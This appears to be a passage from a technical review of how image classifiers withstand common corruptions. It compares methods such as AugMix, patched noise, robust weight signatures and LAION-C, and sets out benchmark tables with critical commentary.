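| Weather | 90.0 | 84.2 | 93.5 |
| Digital | 80.4 | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| Fog alone | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast alone | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 |

AutoAugment improves accuracy on every group of corruptions, and also on fog and contrast, the two corruptions that noise training hurts most. Its mean corruption error (mCE) is 64, compared with 98 for Gaussian noise training and 100 for normal training. Of the fifteen corruptions, only pixelate gets worse, with accuracy falling from 73% to 71%.

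AutoAugment gave similar results on ImageNet. The corruptions were applied in memory, so there was no added compression that could hide a loss on fog. Accuracy rose from 45% to 58% on Gaussian noise, from 57% to 65% on fog and from 44% to 57% on contrast. Accuracy on pixelate improved by 10 points this time, and the only loss was 3 points on zoom blur.

The gain on contrast is less impressive than it looks, because AutoAugment's remaining operations include autocontrast, which stretches an image's range of brightness, and equalize, which spreads the pixel values more evenly. The network therefore still trained on each photograph at different levels of contrast. Solarize, an operation that inverts all pixel values above a threshold, is a likely source of the largest gain, from 54% to 86% on impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues had found that networks trained with solarize had lower error on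 impulse noise. Yin and colleagues caution that AutoAugment does not help everywhere, since it made the network more sensitive to waves of some frequencies.

### How AugMix works

AugMix, by Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its operations from AutoAugment but doesn't need a learned recipe. Soklaski and colleagues describe the procedure for a single training image $x$, after the usual cropping and mirroring:

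1. Set up three chains of operations, each with a length of one, two or three chosen at random.
2. Fill the chains with random draws from nine operations. Five are geometric (rotation, and shearing and shifting in each direction). The other four change pixel values (autocontrast, equalize, solarize, and posterize, which reduces the number of distinct colour values).
3. Run a copy of the image through each chain $A_k$.
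4. Average the three results with random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1.
5. Blend that average with the original image, using a random share $m$ between 0 and 1.

The finished image is

$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\sum_{k=1}^{3}w_k\,A_k(x).$$

For example, suppose one chain shears and rotates the image, a second equalizes it, and a third shifts it. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a share $m$ of 0.6, the finished image is 40% original, 30% sheared and rotated, 18% equalized and 12% shifted. It looks like a faint multiple exposure, but the subject is usually still easy to recognise because the original is part of the blend.

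AugMix also adds a consistency term to the training objective. The network processes the original image and two different AugMix versions of it, which gives three sets of category probabilities, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. With $M$ for their average, the term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

$$\frac13\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The term is zero when the network gives identical answers for all three images. It is also the expensive part of the method, because the network has to process three times as many images.

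Soklaski and colleagues tested which of AugMix's operations reduce error on CIFAR-10-C. A normally trained network had an average error of 27.0%. AugMix with only the five geometric operations cut that to 15.2%, although none of them adds noise, blur or fog. All nine operations cut it to 10.9%, and adding four more that overlap with the benchmark's corruptions (brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness) left it unchanged. AugMix's success on CIFAR-10-C therefore doesn't seem to depend on using operations that resemble the test corruptions.

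They then added single waves of random frequency as a tenth operation, which lowered the error to 9.9%. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-100-C, the waves reduced error by more than 10 points for several noise and digital corruptions compared with ordinary AugMix, but increased it for impulse noise and contrast. Contrast again got worse when training added something like noise, even alongside nine other operations.

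### Noise in patches

A varied mixture can also include noise that covers only part of the image. Patch Gaussian, which Lopes and others introduced in 2019, adds Gaussian noise to a square patch of each training image. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, credit it with preventing the usual loss of accuracy on clean images. A likely reason is that the rest of the image keeps its fine detail, so the network has to cope with noise but can still benefit from using that detail.

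Siedel and colleagues tested patched noise in combination with varied augmentation. They trained a small Wide ResNet with TrivialAugment, which picks operations at random from AutoAugment's list, and it scored 87.1% on CIFAR-10-C. Adding patched noise and random erasing, which blanks out part of the image, raised the score to 91.7%, while clean accuracy stayed at 96.8%. Most of the gain probably came from the noise, because random erasing alone had raised a normally trained network's score by only 1.3 points. They did not train on the kinds of noise in the test sets, though the noise they used may still resemble them.

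Patched noise is not enough on its own, since Patch Gaussian helped very little with unfamiliar corruptions in the tests by Mintun and colleagues.

### Leaving one corruption out

A more direct approach is to train on the benchmark's corruptions and test on one left out of training. Yin and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 for thirteen corruptions. They trained a separate network for each combination of held-out corruption and severity, using the same severity in training and testing. They excluded motion blur and snow because of software problems.

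The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over the five severities. The fourth column is the share of the normal network's errors that the training removed, which compares hard and easy corruptions more fairly. The last column names the most similar corruptions left in the training set, judged by the programs that produce them.

| Held-out corruption | Normal | All but one | Errors removed | Close relatives in training |
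|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 94.5 | 80% | defocus blur |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 93.4 | 80% | speckle noise |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 90.2 | 78% | shot and speckle noise |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 93.5 | 78% | shot noise |
| Pixelate | 73.2 | 93.7 | 76% | the blurs |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 94.1 | 70% | the other blurs |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 95.0 | 67% | Gaussian blur |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 85.0 | 65% | the other blurs |
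| Contrast | 82.3 | 90.2 | 45% | fog |
| Elastic transform | 86.0 | 92.2 | 44% | glass blur, loosely |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 88.1 | 40% | none |
| Fog | 90.0 | 90.6 | 6% | contrast |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 94.1 | −17% | none |

Much of this success comes from training on corruptions similar to the ones being tested. Training on speckle noise is more or less training on shot noise, and the same is true of defocus and Gaussian blur. Performance improves much less on corruptions that have no close match in training. On brightness it even falls by 0.9 points, about as much as on clean images.

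Training on ordinary Gaussian noise alone had already produced a good part of the gains. It raised accuracy on glass blur to 80%, which accounts for 24 of the 28 points gained in the table, and accuracy on pixelate to 90%. On JPEG compression it reached 91%, higher than networks trained on a dozen corruptions.

Fog doesn't fit the explanation based on related corruptions. The program that produces it is almost the same as the one for contrast, yet accuracy on fog rose by less than 1 point when contrast was in the training set. Accuracy on contrast rose by 8 points when contrast was held out and fog was included. The three kinds of noise in the training set may explain fog's small gain. Training on noise alone lowers accuracy on fog by 18 points, so the harm from noise may have nearly cancelled the benefit from contrast. Yin and colleagues could have tested this by leaving out the noises as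 well, but they didn't.

AutoAugment reached 95% on both fog and contrast, well above the all-but-one networks, but only 78% on shot noise, compared with their 93%. The two approaches seem to have complementary strengths, which would explain why adding patched noise to TrivialAugment worked so well.

Geirhos and colleagues had found almost no benefit from the same design, using noises that were stronger and less alike. A stricter experiment would leave out a whole cluster of related corruptions at once.

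### One held-out corruption from each group

*BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) uses the fifteen benchmark corruptions for training and the four extras for testing, the reverse of what Hendrycks and Dietterich intended. The four extras are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate, one from each group. But the network being tested, the student, never trains on any corruption. It learns from a teacher network, which trained on a different and simpler set of photographs with the fifteen corruptions applied.

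The student continues training on its own clean images. At the same time, BIRD (behavior induction via representation-structure distillation) pushes one of its inner layers to organise those images as the teacher does. If the teacher's layer treats two pictures as similar, the student's layer should too, even though the individual numbers in the layers may be quite different. The objective is

$$\alpha L_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}(U,V)\big),$$

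where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $U$ and $V$ are the two layers' outputs for a batch of images, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, equals 1 when both layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale.

The table shows results for teachers trained on CIFAR-10 and students trained on CIFAR-100. The middle columns give percent accuracy on clean images and the four held-out corruptions combined.

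| Student | Before | After | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 51.3 | 54.8 | −2.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 52.0 | 57.4 | −2.0 |
| DenseNet-169 | 54.5 | 59.0 | −2.7 |

On average, the students closed 33% of the gap between a normal network and one trained directly on corrupted images, compared with 16% for the best competing method. With TinyImageNet students, whose images are less like the teacher's, BIRD closed 16% of the gap with a CIFAR-10 teacher and 23% with a CIFAR-100 teacher.

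Speckle noise and Gaussian blur each closely resemble one of the fifteen training corruptions, so spatter and saturate are the better tests. None of the four resembles fog or low contrast, so the experiment can't show whether BIRD avoids the trade-off between noise and fog. It does show that some robustness can pass to a network never trained on corrupted images, though that network loses 2 to 3 points on clean ones.

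The choice of teacher matters a great deal. Pogoncheff and Beyeler compared 432 teacher-student pairs, with teachers trained on random subsets of the corruptions. The best single predictor of success was how well the teacher's features still indicated the right category on corrupted images, which explained more than half of the variation between pairs.

### The price of a single network

Training one network on every corruption lowers accuracy even when no corruption is held out. Cai and colleagues compared a network trained on all nineteen corruptions with nineteen specialists, each trained and tested on a single corruption. The table gives percent accuracy, with the last column showing results for their robust weight signatures, the changes to a network's weights that encode resistance to one corruption.

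| | Clean, normal network | Clean, trained on all | Corrupted, normal network | Corrupted, trained on all | Corrupted, specialists | Corrupted, signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 84.3 | 89.0 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.4 | 67.3 | 36.8 | 57.0 | 64.7 | 58.8 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-16 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 23.6 | 43.6 | 51.6 | 44.7 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 65.7 | 59.2 | 29.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 52.8 |

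The network trained on all nineteen corruptions is far more robust than a normal one, but it scores 5 to 8 points lower than the specialists on corrupted images. It also loses 3 to 9 points on clean images. The gap is larger on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which suggests that covering many corruptions takes up capacity that a network needs for harder tasks.

Nineteen specialists plus a normal network take up twenty times the storage of one network. Signatures are a cheaper substitute. To make a network resistant to corruption $c$, Cai and colleagues add that corruption's signature to the normal weights:

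$$\theta=\theta_{\text{std}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{RWS}_c.$$

They can subtract it later, which restores the original network and its clean accuracy. The signatures in the table cover only the five layers nearest the image. For VGG-16, this worked better than covering the whole network, which gave 75% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 10 points less than in the table. For ResNet-50, covering the whole network was slightly better, at 53.6% against 52.8%, but it takes far more storage. The best strength $\alpha$ increases with severity, from about 0.6 at severity 3 to between 0.9 and 1 at severity 5, but a higher $\alpha$ lowers clean accuracy.

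However, the table assumes that someone always knows which corruption an image has and picks the right signature. Cai and colleagues point this out and suggest sensors or a separate classifier to make the choice. Without that knowledge, a single set of weights has to serve for everything, so they also tried adding several signatures at once:

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{std}}+\sum_c \alpha_c\,\mathrm{RWS}_c.$$

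They combined the signatures for motion blur, Gaussian blur, fog and contrast on TinyImageNet. By changing the strength of each signature, they could shift the network's robustness from one of these corruptions to another, with what they call minimal loss on clean images and on other corruptions. This combination is easy, though, because it contains two blurs and the closely related pair of fog and contrast, but no noise. Combining the signatures for Gaussian noise and fog would have tested the trade-off much better.

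### A high-frequency and a low-frequency specialist

Saikia and colleagues run two specialist models on every image and average their predicted probabilities, so they don't need to know which corruption is present. Both models are first trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. The high-frequency specialist also has the penalty that smooths its first layer's feature maps, and it is trained further on Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur. The low-frequency specialist is trained further on contrast changes.

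In smaller experiments on ImageNet-100, the extra contrast training lowered error on fog, frost and brightness without raising it on clean images. Saikia and colleagues present this as contrary to Yin and colleagues' result with fog noise, but the two findings are compatible if the fading of the picture is what matters. Contrast training also unexpectedly lowered error on some types of noise, but raised it on blur.

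The next table shows results for ResNet-50 networks on the stored ImageNet-C files. The numbers below the first row are corruption errors relative to AlexNet, so lower is better. The group figures are unweighted averages. "Two generalists" means two networks, both trained with AugMix and DeepAugment.

| | Normal | AugMix | AugMix and DeepAugment | Two generalists | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
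| Clean error (%) | 23.9 | 22.5 | 24.2 | 24.0 | 22.7 |
| Noise | 81.7 | 67.0 | 45.0 | 42.3 | 35.0 |
| Blur | 80.5 | 66.5 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| Weather | 69.0 | 64.0 | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.8 |
| Digital | 77.5 | 64.3 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| Fog alone | 66 | 65 | 54 | 53 | 53 |
| Contrast alone | 71 | 57 | 48 | 46 | 35 |
| mCE | 76.7 | 65.3 | 53.6 | 51.9 | 47.9 |

The last two columns give the fair comparison, because averaging any two networks tends to help and doubles the computation. The specialists do better by 7 points on noise and 11 on contrast. They trained on these corruptions, which breaks the benchmark's training rule and partly explains the gains. JPEG compression, which neither specialist trained on, also improves, from 59 to 50, while fog does not change.

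Performance gets worse by 7 points on motion blur and 5 on zoom blur. The extra training probably caused this, since a pair of networks without it scored 47 on motion blur, against 56 with it (lower is better). During that training, Saikia and colleagues replaced AugMix's usual operations with noise and blur, or with contrast. This removed the training images that most resemble motion blur, which are made by laying shifted copies of an image on top of each other.

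Specialising may also matter less than the table suggests. On ImageNet-100, Saikia and colleagues gave two networks the same extra training on noise, blur and contrast together, and the pair had an average error of 29.0% on corrupted images. Dividing that training between two specialists lowered the error to 28.4%. Adding the smoothing penalty to one specialist lowered it further, to 25.9%, which was the larger improvement. Error on clean images rose slightly, from 11.0% to 11.4% and then 11.7%.

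### Recent scores

Siedel and colleagues reported 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in December 2025, with 97.0% on clean images. The earlier method NoisyMix scores 92.78% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. On CIFAR-100-C, Siedel and colleagues' method scores 74.9% and NoisyMix scores 72.1%.

Their method starts with a million artificial images from a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures, and mixes them with the real training photographs. It then repaints some images in the style of paintings. For this, a trained network converts both the photograph and a painting into feature maps, $c$ and $s$, and replaces the photograph's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each map with those of the painting:

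$$\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s).$$

A decoder turns the result back into an image with the photograph's shapes and the painting's textures. TrivialAugment adds more variety, and the version with the highest CIFAR-10-C score also uses random erasing and patched noise.

On CIFAR-100-C, the artificial images help less than the other two methods. Alone, they raise accuracy from 48.8% to 52.0%, while repainting raises it to 62.3% and TrivialAugment to 65.9%. All three together reach 71.6%. The artificial images help considerably more on TinyImageNet-C, where the best version gets about 50%.

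Siedel and colleagues publish only averages, not results for each group, but their average on CIFAR-10-C is high enough to rule out the old trade-off. An average accuracy of 93.54% over fifteen corruptions means that the fifteen error rates add up to about 97 points. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network had errors of 28% on fog and 43% on contrast, which together make 71 points. If the new network had the same errors on these two, its error on the other thirteen corruptions would have to average 2%, which is lower than its 3% error on clean images. It must therefore do much better than the noise-trained network on at least one of the two, and very probably on both.

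The same network is still less accurate on unfamiliar corruptions. Its accuracy is 88.4% on the CIFAR-10 version of the dissimilar corruptions that Mintun and colleagues assembled, about 5 points lower than on CIFAR-10-C.

ImageNet-C scores leave more room for improvement. In 2026, Yang and colleagues reported an mCE of 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, the same as that of the much older ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, although ConvNeXt-base is about 8 points more accurate on clean images. With this training, the ResNet-50 improves on both noise and fog. Its error, converted back from the published ratios, falls from about 71% to 41% on Gaussian noise and from about 54% to 44% on fog.

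## Models trained on web data, and real photographs

Most of the networks discussed so far trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, plus any alterations the researchers added. Many current models instead train on hundreds of millions of images from the web, which include out-of-focus snapshots, heavily compressed JPEGs and pictures taken in fog. If such a model does well on ImageNet-C's blurs, we can't tell from the score alone whether its robustness transferred from other images or it trained on blurred ones.

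### Are the standard corruptions still new?

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to models trained on web data. They searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures for all four groups. This shows that such pictures are in the training data, but not how many there are or how much they help.

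Models trained on computer-generated images provide some indirect evidence. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compared them with similar models trained on real images. One pair used CLIP, a method that learns from images paired with captions. The model trained on real images fell from 68% accuracy on clean images to 44% under shot noise, keeping 65% of its accuracy. The one trained on generated images fell from 55% to 20%, keeping 36%. The gap was larger between two ResNet-50s, with the one trained on real images keeping 70% of its accuracy and the other 12%.

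The researchers' explanation is that real image collections contain common corruptions that generated images lack. If so, even networks trained only on ImageNet have been trained on some noisy and blurred images. But generated images may differ from real ones in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of corruptions. A cleaner test would be to remove the noisy and blurred pictures from a web collection and train a second model on the rest.

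### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues designed six distortions that they thought would be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a patch from another photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and pulls its colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
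- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs onto the picture.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14-by-14 grid.

The LAION-C benchmark applies each of its distortions at five strengths to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 6.25%.

To check that the distortions are unfamiliar, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of the features in two sets of images. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. However, rare examples have little effect on a distance between whole collections. Mintun and colleagues had found that a few similar training images can make a network robust even when the average training image is very different. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist on the web,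 so LAION may contain enough of them to make models robust to similar distortions.

Li and colleagues also treat the difficulty of LAION-C as a sign that its distortions are new to the models. Strong models had similar, high scores on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C varied widely. This evidence is weaker because the team set the highest strength of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess.

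The study compared 58 vision models with 19 students, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over the five distortion strengths. EVA-G is the best model overall, and ViT-H is a large vision transformer first trained on two billion LAION images. The fourth column shows ViT-H after further training on the LAION-C distortions.

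| | EVA-G | ViT-H | ViT-H, trained on the distortions | GPT-4o | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 45.2 | 80.6 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 69.8 | 96.8 | 65.1 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 51.2 | 93.6 | 45.4 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 | 54.2 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 | 36.5 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
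| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2 | 88.2 | 97.8 | 80.1 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| All six | 67.5 | 57.3 | 87.7 | 54.1 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

EVA-G beats the best person by 12 points overall because of its lead on shapes, stickers and the checkerboard. The best person is ahead on the other three distortions. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the overall "best person" score combines the top scores of different people.

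The models may also recognise images differently from people. Stickers hide between 66% and 92% of the object, depending on the strength of the corruption, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models recognise the picture from its background.

A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scores 20%, far below the large models. If the distortions are new to the large models, those models have become better at handling unfamiliar damage, and exposure can't explain all of their progress. But it is hard to credit web data specifically, because the large models also differ in size and training method. EfficientNet-B3, a fairly small network trained only on ImageNet, scores 33%, close to the 36% of a smaller transformer trained on LAION.

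ImageNet-C still has some use for comparing such models. Across 40 models that score at least 60% on it, its rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's tau) is 0.66, so the two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 83% of the time.

### Which corruptions current models find hard

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, studied which familiar corruptions still cause problems, whereas *LAION-C* examined whether corruptions are familiar. They tested four CLIP models from OpenAI, trained on 400 million captioned images, and two DINOv2 models from Meta, trained on 142 million unlabeled images.

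These models turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use to classify it or estimate depth. Liu and colleagues measured how far the embedding moves when the image changes. Write $f$ for the model, scaled so that every embedding has length 1, and $P(x,k)$ for image $x$ altered with strength $k$. Their measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the altered copies:

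$$r=\min_c\max_{k\in K}\left\|f(P(x,k))-c\right\|_2.$$

The radius is 0 if the perturbations leave the embedding unchanged, and it is at most 1. In practice, each perturbation was applied at five evenly spaced strengths. Accuracy on the perturbed images fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so the radius can predict how much accuracy a classifier will lose.

The table gives the average drop in accuracy on ImageNet, in percentage points. The CLIP classifier matches images to category names without further training, while the DINOv2 classifier has a single trained layer on top of the embeddings. On clean images, CLIP's accuracy is 68.4% and DINOv2's is 86.6%.

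| Perturbation | Group in ImageNet-C | Loss, CLIP | Loss, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | noise | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Defocus blur | blur | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Glass blur | blur | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Frost | weather | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Fog | weather | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Brightness | weather | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Elastic transform | digital | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| JPEG compression | digital | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Contrast | digital | 1.1 | 0.2 |

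The two blurs reduce accuracy the most, followed by frost, and effects still vary within the weather and digital groups. Frost lowers the CLIP classifier's accuracy about three times as much as fog does, and elastic transform lowers it more than four times as much as contrast does. Fog and contrast, on which noise training usually makes models less accurate, are among the mildest perturbations here. These losses depend on the strengths that Liu and colleagues chose, so a small loss on noise may be partly due to weak noise.

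Larger models did not consistently have more stable embeddings. The larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one, but the larger CLIP models were generally less stable than their smaller counterparts. Between a CLIP and a DINOv2 transformer of the same size, which was more stable depended on the perturbation. DINOv2 was more stable under JPEG compression (a radius of 0.038, against 0.084 for CLIP), and CLIP was more stable under defocus blur (0.108, against 0.146 for DINOv2).

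*VLM-RobustBench* tests eleven models that answer questions about images, using a wider range of alterations. The models come from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. It applies 42 alterations at three strengths each and seven that are either on or off, such as flipping the picture, for a total of 133 settings. The main results are averages over nine of the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One of these sets, MMBench, depends more on the picture than the other.

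MMBench scores fell most when an alteration changed the position or sampling of pixels. A resampling operation called upsample lowered scores by up to 34 points at its highest strength. A vertical flip lowered them by 10.3 points on average, and only three of the 42 graded alterations (upsample, elastic transform and zoom blur) lowered them more at their highest strength. A strong reduction in brightness lowered scores by only 1.6 points.

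Some of the lost accuracy would be hard to notice in a plain score, because a model can often guess the answer from the question alone. The researchers therefore also divide the loss by the benefit of having the picture at all:

$$\text{relative corruption error}=\frac{\text{accuracy with clean image}-\text{accuracy with altered image}}{\text{accuracy with clean image}-\text{accuracy with no image}}.$$

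On MMBench, the strongest upsample setting removed 66% of that benefit, and elastic transform removed 54%. Zoom blur came well behind at 25%.

The four groups of ImageNet-C do not match this pattern well. The benchmark puts elastic transform in the digital group, and zoom blur and glass blur in the blur group. It has no flips and no group for spatial changes, although Laugros and colleagues found a cluster of spatial transformations when they measured which corruptions go together.

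Mild glass blur lowered performance on MMBench by 8.1 points, more than the stronger settings of the same corruption did. This suggests that damage does not simply increase across the three settings. The benchmark uses its own corruption strengths, so its mild glass blur may not match ImageNet-C's.

The researchers suggest that spatial changes are so harmful because they disturb the image patches that vision transformers use, and most of these models rely on vision transformers. That can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues found transformers more stable than comparable ResNets on all nine perturbations, including glass blur and elastic transform. Questions about where things are in a picture may depend more on position than classification does.

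Strong shot noise lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points but the Qwen models' by only 5.1, so averaging across model families can hide a serious weakness in one of them.

These comparisons don't measure transfer, because testing a finished model shows which corruptions are hard for it, but not whether training on one would help or harm its performance on the others. To find that out, researchers have to change the training and compare the results. Li and colleagues trained ViT-H further on LAION-C's distortions, but they tested it on the same distortions, so their result doesn't show whether the training transfers to other corruptions.

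### Changing how DINOv2 trains

*FastDINOv2* compares ways of training a current kind of model, although on ImageNet rather than web data. DINOv2 trains a student network to match a teacher network's output for different crops of the same image. *FastDINOv2* makes two changes to this procedure.

One method was a curriculum that trained the network on shrunken images with little fine detail for the first three-quarters of training, then on full-resolution images for the last quarter. The other method added Gaussian noise in patches, as Patch Gaussian does. The combined method added this noise only during the full-resolution stage.

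The table shows the change in accuracy for each corruption, in percentage points, on ImageNet-100-C, the 100-category version of ImageNet-C. The researchers group the corruptions by frequency. The table compares networks trained for 200 epochs with the curriculum or the combined method against an ordinary DINOv2 trained for 250. For noise patches alone, both networks trained for 200 epochs.

| Frequency | Corruption | Curriculum | Noise patches | Both |
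|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Brightness | +0.4 | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| Low | Contrast | +3.8 | +1.9 | +4.6 |
| Low | Fog | +1.2 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| Low | Frost | +1.7 | +3.4 | +3.7 |
| Middle | Defocus blur | −1.8 | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| Middle | Gaussian blur | −2.4 | −1.8 | +0.1 |
| Middle | Glass blur | +0.1 | +1.2 | +3.4 |
| Middle | Motion blur | +2.2 | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Middle | Zoom blur | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
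| Middle | Snow | +0.8 | −1.4 | +0.7 |
| High | Gaussian noise | −2.5 | +27.0 | +25.4 |
| High | Shot noise | −2.0 | +24.4 | +24.3 |
| High | Impulse noise | −1.4 | +27.6 | +27.7 |
| High | Speckle noise | −1.6 | +19.2 | +20.7 |
| Mixed | Elastic transform | −0.9 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Mixed | JPEG compression | −0.6 | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| Mixed | Pixelate | −1.3 | −0.5 | −2.6 |
| Mixed | Saturate | −0.7 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
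| Mixed | Spatter | +0.2 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| | Clean images | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

The curriculum improved accuracy on all four low-frequency corruptions and lowered it on all four noises, as the frequency explanation predicts for a network that relies more on fine detail. This is surprising because the curriculum starts with coarse images. The researchers suggest that the network emphasises fine detail because it sees that detail late in training.

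They describe noise patches as having the opposite effect. This holds for noise, where the patches raised accuracy by 19 to 28 points, but not for the low-frequency corruptions, where accuracy also rose, by 1.7 to 3.4 points. A simple trade-off between frequencies would have lowered accuracy there. The patches leave the rest of each image untouched, which may again be why the network could improve on noise without getting worse on fog or contrast.

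The combined method kept nearly all of the gain on noise and raised average accuracy over the nineteen corruptions from 46.8% to 52.9%. The advantage disappeared with a bigger network trained on all of ImageNet. Average error on ImageNet-C was then 56.7%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary DINOv2, though the combined method took about 10 days to train instead of 17. The smaller experiment used only 50,000 training images, so its results may not apply to a model trained on 142 million.

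### From altered images to real photographs

A corruption that is new to a model is still simulated. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tested whether robustness to altered images carries over to unaltered photographs that differ from the training set. It evaluated 204 ImageNet models, including 86 designed to be robust and 30 trained on much more data.

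More accurate models usually do better on new photographs as well, so the researchers introduced effective robustness. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on ordinary test images, using models with no special training. If $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is a model's accuracy on ordinary test images and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the new ones, its effective robustness is

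$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

If the curve predicts 70% for a model and it reaches 72%, its effective robustness is 2 points.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" found that robustness to altered images was at most a weak predictor of effective robustness on photographs. Most special training methods gave no benefit on the photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. On photographs collected separately from ImageNet, several models trained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5 points of effective robustness, and a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images lost 0.2.

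Results differed on video frames, where the researchers scored each model by its worst answer among frames close to a chosen one, a task that resembles resisting small adversarial changes. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on another. However, the ResNet-50s among them were less accurate than ordinary ResNet-50s on both sets, by averages of 8.5 and 0.7 points, because they were less accurate to begin with.

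Laugros and colleagues replied in 2021 that the choice of corruptions matters. They randomly assembled thousands of small benchmarks from their six clusters. For 21 models, they correlated the drop in accuracy on each benchmark with the drop on five sets of images that no algorithm had altered. ImageNet-V2 was collected by repeating ImageNet's process, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and settings. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain artworks and drawings. The table gives the average correlations.

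| | 2 clusters, 6 corruptions | 3 clusters, 6 corruptions | 6 clusters, 6 corruptions | 6 clusters, 18 corruptions | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.667 | 0.680 | 0.701 | 0.729 | 0.642 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.635 | 0.653 | 0.678 | 0.707 | 0.565 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.651 | 0.674 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.641 |
| ObjectNet | 0.695 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.796 | 0.807 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.691 | 0.733 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.857 |
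| Average | 0.668 | 0.694 | 0.716 | 0.748 | 0.702 |

When the number of corruptions is fixed at six, covering more clusters improves the prediction for all five sets. Six corruptions, one from each cluster, predict slightly better on average than ImageNet-C's fifteen. Laugros and colleagues also found that making some clusters much larger than others in benchmarks of twelve corruptions lowered the average correlation from 0.740 to 0.680.

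ImageNet-V2 is the clear exception in this comparison, because ImageNet-C predicts results on it better than the balanced benchmarks do. Laugros and colleagues leave the reason open. ImageNet-V2 is the set most like ordinary test images, and the 2020 study found that ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on it almost perfectly. ImageNet-C may therefore predict these results well because its scores reflect a model's general quality.

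The same issue may explain why correlations of around 0.7 look much stronger than the "weak" relationship found in 2020. The earlier study removed the effect of ordinary accuracy, while Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy. They say that the models they compared had similar ordinary accuracy, but the 21 models range from a ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101 with extra training data. A better model could have smaller drops on every benchmark. Their evidence that varied benchmarks predict better is convincing, but it doesn't show that robustness to corruptions itself transfers.

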